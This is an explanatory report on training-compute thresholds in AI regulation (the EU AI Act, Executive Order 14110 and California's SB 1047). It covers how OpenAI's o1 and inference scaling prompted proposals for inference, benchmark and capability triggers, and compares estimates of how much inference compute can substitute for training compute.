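# Training-compute thresholds in AI law after o1: the proposals for inference, benchmark and capability triggers, 2024–2025

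## What were the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, and why did lawmakers count training compute?

A training-compute threshold makes a legal duty depend on how much computation a developer used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States wrote three such rules in 2023 and 2024. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order on AI and a California bill, SB 1047, set it ten times higher, at 10^26. The rules set extra duties for developers above the threshold: reporting to the government in one case, and safety testing and protection against theft in others.

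In September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o1, a model that does better on hard problems when it computes for longer before answering. The three rules counted the computation used to train a model, which lawmakers took as a sign of how dangerous it might be, but not the computation it used to answer. Over the following year, researchers, lawyers and legislators argued about what to add to the rules.

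### Operations, training and inference

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A legal threshold is a total for a whole training run, whereas chip makers quote a speed, in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has covered, so a chip's rating corresponds to the car's speed. An A100 chip can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) converts to about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25.

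Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, they run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes a pre-training run over 15.6 trillion tokens for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. All later training is called post-training. It uses far less compute, and it teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. Post-training includes fine-tuning, the adjustment of a finished model on additional data.

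A model also uses compute each time it answers a user, which is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that all the answers to all users together can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). "Inference compute" can therefore be very small or very large, depending on whether one counts a single request or all of them.

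### How much computing is 10^26?

Meta's 405-billion-parameter model makes a good yardstick because the company published its figures. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For Meta's model that gives

6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

which matches the total that Meta reports. Anyone who knows the planned size of a model and its dataset can do this sum before renting a single chip.

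The run took 30.84 million hours of chip time on NVIDIA's H100, according to the Meta figures on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page. Dividing one by the other,

3.8 × 10^25 operations ÷ (30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip.

That is about 35% of the H100's theoretical peak, which NVIDIA puts at 989 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit numbers usual in training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for one another. Suppose a developer works at Meta's pace with 16,000 chips, about as many as Meta had, and pays the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assume. The two legal lines then look like this:

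| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours | 8.1 million | 81 million |
| Time on 16,000 chips | 21 days | 211 days |
| Rental cost | $15 million | $146 million |

Heim and Koessler estimate lower costs, $7 million for 10^25 and $70 million for 10^26. The difference is due to efficiency, since at $1.80 an hour their totals imply chips running at about 70% of peak, twice what Meta achieved. They also call the rental price rather optimistic and exclude staff and every experiment before the final run. The higher estimates are probably a better guide to what a developer paid in 2024.

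Both thresholds were high compared with earlier models when lawmakers set them. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations and Google's PaLM, from 2022, took 2.5 × 10^24, according to the appendix of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The EU threshold is about 32 times the GPT-3 figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one.

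The thresholds have since become easier to reach. In December 2025, Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about a week.

### Why training compute stood in for capability

Lawmakers wanted to identify models that might help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. They used training compute as a proxy for such capabilities because of scaling laws, the empirical finding that models tend to perform better when trained with more compute.

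During training, developers measure the model's error in predicting the next token of real text, which is called the loss. Scaling laws describe how loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve as developers increase compute, with parameters and data growing in proportion. The curve is reliable enough for companies to use in planning. Meta's team, for example, trained several small models on each candidate mix of data and used the results to forecast how a large model would perform on the same mix.

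Models with a lower loss tend to perform better on tasks people recognise, as Meta's family of models shows. The compute figures below are Epoch AI's, and the scores, in percent, come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Parameters | Training compute | MMLU | MATH | GPQA |
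|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 69.4 | 51.9 | 32.8 |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 83.6 | 68.0 | 46.7 |
| 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 87.3 | 73.8 | 51.1 |

Every score rises with compute, though the initial ninefold increase raised scores far more than the sixfold increase that followed. The table understates the effect of compute, because Meta trained the smaller models for longer than the scaling laws recommend and used the largest one to improve them in post-training.

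Loss predicts a model's real abilities less reliably than compute predicts loss. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of early versions of GPT-3, which scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since people judge a self-driving car by whether it crashes. For regulators, the jumps make compute a poor predictor of any particular ability, but they are also a reason to look closely at any model larger than those that came before.

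Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. According to research cited in the same article, their effect is equivalent to doubling the training compute about every nine months. If that pace holds, a developer could match the performance of a 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations two and a half years later.

### The three rules

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer may still argue that its model poses no such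 risk, and the Commission may designate models on other grounds.

Executive Order 14110 came earlier, on 30 October 2023, and required less. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights (the trained parameters) and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The order left it to the Secretary to define which models were covered. Until then, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

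The order also required owners of a computing cluster in a single data centre to report it if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

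California's SB 1047 would have gone furthest. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The final text, archived as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation, defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, using compute that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. An earlier draft also had a clause based on benchmark performance. The developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, assess before release whether it could cause mass casualties or damage on the order of $500 million, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

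Fine-tuning had a separate threshold. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties of its developer. Below that threshold, the result would have been a "derivative", and the original developer would have remained responsible for it.

In its June analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the compute in the bill's main threshold. It reasoned that a 10^25 model might one day prove dangerous, or that 10^26 models might turn out harmless once far larger ones existed. The committee was more worried about the threshold for fine-tuning, which was nearly a third of the main one. OpenAI's guidance suggested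 that 50 to 100 examples, perhaps 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour, while a leaked and possibly unreliable figure put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning threshold was therefore many orders of magnitude above the compute needed to start changing a model's behaviour.

To address this, the committee let a state agency revise the operation counts from 2027, but the agency could not change the $100 million condition in the statute. By the estimates above, a run of just over 10^26 operations cost between $70 million and $146 million in 2024, so an efficient developer could already have met the compute condition but spent too little to be covered. As chips got cheaper, more developers would have escaped coverage this way until the legislature changed the dollar figure.

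### The case for a first filter

The fullest defence of these thresholds before o1 came from Heim and Koessler, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, who last revised their paper in August 2024. They mainly argued that regulators need an easy way to identify which few of a very large number of AI models deserve a close look, and that training compute was the best measure available for this.

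Lawmakers had reasons to count compute besides its correlation with capability. Compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate. The developer can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, which matters if a regulator wants the weights to be secure during training. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. The threshold is also hard to cheat, because with a given method, a developer that cuts compute to stay below it gets a weaker model. On a benchmark, a developer can arrange a low score without making the model less capable. And because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves startups and university groups alone.

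Heim and Koessler acknowledge that capability evaluations and direct estimates of risk track risk more closely than compute does. But evaluations require skilled work and an existing model, and they can't easily prove that an ability is absent. Another possible measure, the number of users, is known only after release. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute to decide which developers must notify the regulator and test their models, and using the test results to decide which safeguards those developers must adopt. They think crossing the compute threshold should also justify a few precautions, such as strong security, that the developer may drop if the model proves harmless.

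Other regulators work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency does a full assessment of ecological risk only if a contaminant first exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act gives extra duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, a number that is not meant to mark the point at which a platform becomes harmful.

The filter argument also helps explain why the two thresholds differ by a factor of ten. In mid-2024 the most advanced models had been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The American threshold of 10^26 covered only models trained with more compute than any known model, on the theory that the dangers of unprecedented models are the hardest to predict. The European threshold of 10^25 also covered the leading models of the day, which brings more oversight but also a greater risk of burdening developers whose models turn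 out to be safe.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is a weak proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose, and performance on some tasks has got worse with scale. Risk depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which no property of the model captures. The thresholds also need regular revision, and the reasons for revising them conflict. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because developers then need less compute to train an equally dangerous model, but also a reason to raise it, because smaller developers can do more with the compute they have and come within its scope. Cheaper chips bring in smaller firms as well. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of compute per dollar every 2.1 years, and at that rate a 10^26 run will cost in seven years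 what a 10^25 run costs now.

Their most consequential choice was to count only pre-training compute. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, but they gave three reasons for leaving it out. First, scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so there is no comparable evidence for a combined total. Second, fine-tuning used little compute, usually around 1% of pre-training and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Third, many firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so requiring a new count each time would burden many small companies. The EU's lawmakers, by contrast, included some post-training compute in their total.

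The last reason is the strongest and does not depend on the state of the technology. The second held in 2024 but would stop holding once developers found it worthwhile to spend heavily after pre-training. To account for the hidden gains, Heim and Koessler suggested setting the threshold by looking at finished products such as ChatGPT, perhaps with a safety margin of about a factor of ten. This relied on their forecast that post-training improvements would stay incremental and were unlikely to let a model match others with orders of magnitude more pre-training. They allowed that pre-training might come to matter less, but expected any such change to be gradual.

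### Which models were above the lines

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) used Epoch AI's database as of 30 December 2024 and found around 20 models that appeared to exceed 10^25 operations, but no known model above 10^26. By the last weeks of Executive Order 14110, no publicly known model had therefore crossed its general threshold, although companies also had to report planned runs, which the public would not have seen.

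Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 operations. Those from 2023 and 2024 include OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama, xAI's Grok-2, and Mistral Large 2 from the French company Mistral. Only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and both came out in 2025.

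Most of these figures are outsiders' estimates, because few developers publish their compute. Where Epoch AI lacked details of the hardware or the data, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, relying, as the laws do, on the correlation between compute and capability. When its researchers tested the method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put a model such as Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6 × 10^25, on either side of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Developers know their own totals, so the uncertainty is a bigger problem for outside observers than for applying the law.

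The method gave no estimate of o1's training compute, because the model's benchmark scores came partly from the extra compute it used to answer and so no longer indicated how much had gone into training. Epoch AI left the estimate blank but listed o1 as probably above 10^25, reasoning that OpenAI had likely built it on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

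## How did commentators judge the thresholds after o1?

The argument over o1 started from two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model on 12 September. Both plot o1's accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. In the first, accuracy rises with the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. In the second, accuracy rises with the time the finished model spends on a problem before answering. During that time it writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, in which it can correct a mistake or try a different approach.

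Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. ARC Prize, which runs a test of spatial reasoning, explained that a straight line on such a chart means accuracy grows linearly while compute grows exponentially. Its trial of o1 on 400 puzzles took 70 hours, compared with half an hour for GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord remarked in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that such charts look like healthy progress to readers who haven't checked the axis.

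OpenAI's scores give a rough idea of how much o1 gained from more compute at inference. On the 2024 AIME mathematics exams, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000. A thousand times the compute therefore raised the score by 19 percentage points, or about six for each tenfold increase. A version of o1 with further training in programming also improved with more attempts on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with a limit of 50 submissions per problem and 362, above the gold-medal line, with a limit of 10,000. Most of these figures describe the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released. The public had access only to o1-mini, a smaller model, and o1-preview, an early version that solved 45% of the exam problems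 in a single attempt.

The law would have treated gains from training and gains from longer thinking differently. Reinforcement learning is training, so the EU's cumulative total could include it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that OpenAI's training chart for o1 probably shows only reinforcement learning compute, since a chart of total compute would imply that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 without finishing their pre-training. No rule counted thinking time, so a developer could increase it by any amount without changing its legal position.

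### Hooker's case, two months earlier

Critics objected to the thresholds before o1 was released. In July 2024, Sara Hooker (2024) called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* condensed her essay into a primer for policymakers.

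Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and ability changes too fast for a fixed number to reflect it. She cites the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, where the best scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily beat Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. The comparison somewhat overstates her point because it measures size by parameters, not training operations. Meta used 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train that small Llama, more than twice what OpenAI used for GPT-3, which has over twenty times as many parameters. An operation count therefore reflects the part of small models' progress that comes from longer training, but misses the gains from cleaner data and better training methods, which Hooker also documents.

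She had also considered inference, noting that a count of training operations leaves out techniques such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, prompting a model to reason step by step, connecting it to a search system, and giving it longer inputs. She wrote that the number of training operations may become irrelevant if a user can paste sensitive biological data into a model's input. Her estimate of the effect, gains of five to twenty times, comes from limited early work and matches the range Heim and Koessler gave for post-training.

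Commentators also criticized how the thresholds were defined. The rules did not specify how to count compute for a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each request, or for a product that chains several models together. A developer could avoid the American threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Two models trained with equal compute fall under the same rules even if only one has had safety training. None of the policies explained why its threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26.

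Hooker wanted to keep thresholds but have regulators scrutinise the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures, which could include compute. The EU's poverty-risk line is also relative, set at 60% of median income. A relative threshold never needs resetting and gives regulators a predictable number of models to examine, which she thought would help new government institutes build expertise. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cited her essay for the problem that inference can change a model's risk without additional training.

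### Ball and the models that might slip under

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, had also criticized the thresholds before o1. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published there in the spring of 2024, he compared them with American banking law, which adds duties as a bank gets bigger. He argued that banks want to grow regardless of how the law affects their incentives, whereas AI developers want to use less compute for the same result, so a compute threshold measures something every company is trying to reduce.

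Heim and Koessler treated better algorithms and cheaper chips as reasons to keep revising the thresholds. Ball thought that no revision would work, because a threshold that rose with the largest models would cover only a few big companies, which already tested their models, and a fixed one would cover much of the industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) later forecast how many models fixed thresholds would cover, with medians of 165 above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 above 10^25 at the end of 2024.

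Within a week of OpenAI's release, Ball made a new argument in Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien* that thresholds based on training compute were "probably going to fail". He wrote that he would be surprised if o1-preview or o1-mini had crossed the threshold in the executive order, the AI Act or SB 1047. He thought o1 disproved the laws' assumption that developers could add much capability only by making models bigger, and complicated their assumption that training compute determined what a model could do. He was more impressed by o1-mini than by o1-preview, because it beat GPT-4o and the largest Llama on the AIME yet ran so fast that he guessed it might nearly fit on consumer hardware. He reasoned that a successor with dangerous coding skills could fall below every threshold anyone had proposed.

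Ball was guessing at the models' size, and his guess holds up better for the American thresholds than for the European one. If Epoch AI was right that o1 probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold already covered the model that was supposed to have undermined it, though o1-mini may well have fallen below. Ball himself noted that the EU could classify models on other grounds, and that OpenAI had given the US AI Safety Institute early access to the new models. He correctly expected the method to spread quickly, with a Chinese company producing a similar model within a few months. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025.

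He returned to the subject in October in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published on Hyperdimensional. He wrote that SB 1047 had been "becoming outdated before it even became law", since neither o1 model would have met its test. He also described the bill's original threshold as based entirely on compute, which was not quite right. According to *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, on the blog thezvi, the earlier text also covered any model that its developer expected to match what 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024. The legislature later replaced that clause with the $100 million cost condition. It is hard to say whether the clause would have covered o1, since there was no known model of that size to compare it with.

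The October article adds that a developer could split one training run among several data centres and stay below the reporting line at each. Ball did not expect the leading American companies to hide their training this way, and he was unsure how far the technique would go. He also allowed that the executive order's threshold had been a plausible first draft, good enough to get four large companies to talk to the government about their plans. His deeper objection was to regulating models at all. He wrote that even the best threshold would leave "serious downsides", and that covering inference as well would mean surveillance of how people use AI. He preferred rules for what people do with AI, along with technical standards and better public institutions.

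### What Newsom objected to

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, seventeen days after the o1 announcement. AI Safety Newsletter's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, from the Center for AI Safety, covered both events in one issue. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention o1, reasoning models or inference, so it offers no direct evidence that the announcement influenced the veto.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was the older one about model size. He wrote that the key question was whether a law should go by the cost and number of computations behind a model or by the system's actual risks. He argued that a bill aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out equally dangerous or worse, but he gave no example of such a model.

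Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, so it would have held large models to strict standards for "even the most basic functions". Acting on his objection about size would mean extending the law to small models, whereas acting on this one would mean attaching duties to particular uses, which would free large models from many of those duties. Newsom did not choose between the two. He did accept the bill's aim, agreeing with its author that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He called for safety protocols with enforceable penalties and thought the state might have to act without Congress.

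In the same month he asked three experts for advice on rules for generative AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which was less critical of thresholds than the veto had been, calling them "often imperfect but necessary". The report advised lawmakers to make the threshold values easy to change and to be ready to replace the metric too.

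### The defence of a crude filter

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, replied to Newsom in October 2024 with *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. It argued that the rules target risks that no current model poses but a future one might, such as giving an amateur real help with a bioweapon. The leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so such abilities would probably appear first in models trained with more compute than any before. A regulator could therefore set a threshold between GPT-4's training compute and the amount expected for GPT-5, require tests of every model above it, and raise the threshold if the tests found nothing.

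Heim and Koessler had defended the same two-step design. It means a law need not make Newsom's choice between counting computations and judging actual risks, since it can do one and then the other. Heim and Koessler had already called the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided". Transformer argued that without a first filter, startups would have to pay for testing that their models plainly did not need. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to risk getting caught lying to the government about its training run.

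Transformer conceded that models like o1 might cause the thresholds to miss more dangerous systems. It suggested counting reinforcement-learning compute, counting inference compute, or restoring something like the earlier SB 1047 clause on similar capabilities, though it admitted that the last was "a bit of a fudge".

The concession matters more than Transformer allowed, because o1 is a hard case for the design it recommended. Ball reported that OpenAI now rated the bioweapons risk of its models "moderate", meaning that they might give an expert some meaningful help. The filter was meant to find this kind of risk early, but a threshold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would probably have missed o1, whose base model seems to have been in GPT-4o's class. A lower threshold would have caught it. Heim and Koessler had suggested a safety margin of about a factor of ten for gains after pre-training, which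 would reduce a threshold of 10^26 to 10^25, the European level.

Lennart Heim, by then at RAND, an American research institute, discussed o1 around the turn of the year in an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. His subject was export controls on chips, not legal thresholds. He described inference scaling as a new paradigm that coexists with the old one. Larger models tend to be better at reasoning step by step, so he expected scale to keep bringing gains, perhaps up to some ceiling. Export controls still work after this shift because a country needs chips to run models as well as to train them. Legal thresholds are more vulnerable to it because they count only training compute. Heim also expected the boundary between training and deployment to blur as developers used existing models to generate data and feedback for new ones.

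### Three separate claims

Critics in autumn 2024 often conflated three claims: that compute thresholds miss some dangerous models, that lawmakers should stop using thresholds to trigger duties, and that regulating AI models is a mistake. Commentators differed on which of these they accepted.

| | Thresholds miss dangerous models | Stop using them as a trigger | Regulating models is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
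| Hooker | Yes | Only as the sole, fixed measure | Not claimed |
| Ball (Hyperdimensional) | Yes | Yes, except perhaps for reporting | Largely yes |
| Newsom | Yes | Yes, as SB 1047 used them | No |
| Transformer | Yes, some | No | No |

Commentators all agreed that compute thresholds miss some models they should catch, but they disagreed about what follows from that. An imperfect threshold is still worth having if the alternatives cost more or miss more. To justify dropping thresholds altogether, a critic has to propose a better filter, as Hooker tried to do with her index, or show that the misses outweigh the catches. The case of o1 does little to settle the disagreement, because it is only one model and it probably exceeded the European threshold.

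Opposing model regulation also requires showing that every other way of choosing which models to regulate is unworkable. Ball argued that a law covering small models would burden much of the industry, and that one covering inference would require monitoring users. But even before o1 existed, he had advised against regulating models, so its release strengthened a position he already held. Hooker's and Newsom's objections don't support his opposition to model regulation, since both wanted closer scrutiny of dangerous models and doubted only that compute alone could identify them.

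### Ord's two verdicts

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, softened his view during 2025 of how much inference scaling threatens training-compute thresholds. In February, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought, he wrote that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training compute, and he headed the passage "Breaking the strategy of AI governance via compute thresholds". In October the Centre for the Governance of AI published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, in which he wrote that the same trend would "potentially undermine" such measures and changed "Breaking" in the heading to "Complicate".

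The central example is the same in both. A developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, well under every general threshold, and then lets it use 10,000 times more inference compute. It might then perform like a model trained with 10^27. The February version includes a rule of thumb, in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8, or roughly 10^27 operations.

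Someone could use 100,000 times the usual compute on only a few important tasks. Ord acknowledged that many techniques stop improving results beyond some point, so most of that compute might be wasted on a GPT-4-level model. But he expected companies to find ways to keep improving results with more compute, and pointed to OpenAI's o3, which had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

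In October he added that a weaker link between training compute and capability "does not necessarily imply that compute thresholds should be abandoned". He reasoned that models trained with a great deal of compute also improve with more inference, that the most capable models will probably still be compute-heavy, and that inference techniques run into plateaus. He had discussed these plateaus in February, when he expected research to overcome them soon.

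The point about large models changes the conclusion because it separates two purposes of a threshold. If every developer can multiply its results with inference, the one with the most training compute probably stays ahead, so a training-compute threshold still picks out the leaders. But falling below the threshold no longer guarantees that a model is harmless. In February Ord had described the thresholds as separating systems that could be dangerous from those that could not, and inference makes them less reliable for that purpose. They remain much better suited to finding the few models that deserve a close look, which is how Heim and Koessler had defended them.

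In the February version, Ord imagined pre-training stuck at about the level of GPT-4, and in the October version at about GPT-5. By October there were reports that xAI had spent roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training, about 10^26 operations. Ord noted that performance did not seem to have improved much, and took this as inconclusive support for his assumption that most gains would come from inference at deployment. For the thresholds, the amount of compute matters more than the performance gain. Heim and Koessler had left post-training out of their count partly because it usually added around 1% to the total. At Grok 4's ratio, post-training doubles the total, so a law that ignored it would miss half of the training compute.

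Ord also considered a future in which companies use inference mainly internally, running a model at great length to produce training data for its successor. Such inference counts as training compute, so the resulting models would pass the EU threshold. But he read the Act as requiring oversight only once a model reaches the EU market, and he worried that a company could make its internal models much more capable without outsiders knowing.

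Both versions of Ord's proposals suggest a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning. He acknowledges in both that this would make a clear rule less clear. The October version adds triggers based on tests of a model's capabilities with a large inference budget. Other researchers had never seen inference as fatal to compute thresholds. In the same month as Ord's first version, Pistillo and Villalobos described thresholds as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" and treated inference as one of several loopholes that lawmakers could close.

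Ord's February verdict depended heavily on the jump from 10^24 to 10^27. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla checked that jump against data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026) and concluded that the thresholds remain viable, because the gains from inference level off and models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget.

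## How much training compute can inference replace?

Ord's example of a 10^24 model that performs like a 10^27 one and Ruiloba Portilla's reply both depend on an exchange rate and a plateau. The exchange rate is how much extra inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute. The plateau is the point beyond which more inference compute stops improving a model's answers. Researchers had estimated the exchange rate before o1 existed, and later data have changed the estimate little. They know less about the plateau, which varies with the task and with how the developer trained the model.

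### Estimates from before o1

Most figures in the debate go back to *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, which Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI published in July 2023. They studied five techniques for shifting compute between the two stages. To reduce inference compute, a developer can train a smaller model on more text than usual, which takes more training compute, or prune parameters after training. To get more from a model by using more inference compute, a user can sample many answers to one question, have the model search through possible moves as a chess program does, or prompt it to reason step by step. Villalobos and Atkinson plotted the combinations of training and inference compute that give the same performance, and used these curves to estimate how far a developer could reduce one before the increase in the other became unreasonable.

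Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* found that AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each contest problem, could save one order of magnitude of training compute by using 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The rate varied by technique, so the paper offers only a rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats: each technique saves about one order of magnitude of compute at one stage in exchange for somewhat more than one at the other. The first paper expects that combining two techniques would save two or three orders of magnitude and that adding more would rarely help.

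Villalobos and Atkinson made an exception for tasks in which a computer can easily check an answer and a wrong answer does no harm, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. On such tasks, increasing inference compute by six orders of magnitude could save three orders of magnitude in training compute. They thought few economically important tasks would qualify, but named hacking and chip design as candidates. Hacking is also one of the dangers lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the thresholds.

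The report could not estimate a range for step-by-step reasoning, the technique that mattered most a year later, because in 2023 people either used it or did not. Nobody could increase the amount of reasoning gradually, as OpenAI later did with o1.

Ord relied on that report and on Andy Jones's 2021 experiments with AI players of the board game Hex. In the version of his essay that Forethought published, he concluded that a tenfold increase in inference is often worth 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pre-training. His November 2025 essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* summarized the same evidence as a thousandfold increase in inference being equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training. Pistillo and Villalobos also started from the 2023 report. They estimated that two to three orders of magnitude of extra inference save about two orders of magnitude of training, after which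 capabilities usually plateau. In mathematics and coding, they estimated that five to six orders of magnitude of extra inference save three to four of training.

These figures share a source and, in one case, an author, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that estimates of such savings in training compute come from experiments that were not designed to measure them.

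### Many attempts at the same problem

The simplest way to spend more inference compute is to give a model the same problem many times and keep the best answer. Two months before o1, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this with up to 10,000 answers per problem from freely downloadable models. It reported coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer was right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bug reports, the tests stopped at 250 attempts per problem to save money. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time, which made one attempt with a mixture of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43%.

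Coverage on most tasks followed a simple formula,

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b),

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative numbers that the researchers fitted for each model and task. With one attempt the formula gives exp(a), the model's ordinary success rate. As k grows, coverage approaches 100% ever more slowly. The two DeepSeek figures imply a = −1.84 and b = −0.21, and with those values 10,000 attempts would fix about 76% of the bugs. On that extrapolation, the first 250-fold increase in compute adds 40 percentage points and a further 40-fold increase adds 20.

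A model also needs some initial ability for repeated attempts to help. Eight small models from the Pythia family solved none of the programming-contest problems even with 10,000 attempts at each, perhaps because they had seen little code in training. They had some ability in mathematics, and one of them went from solving 0.27% of the mathematics problems with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

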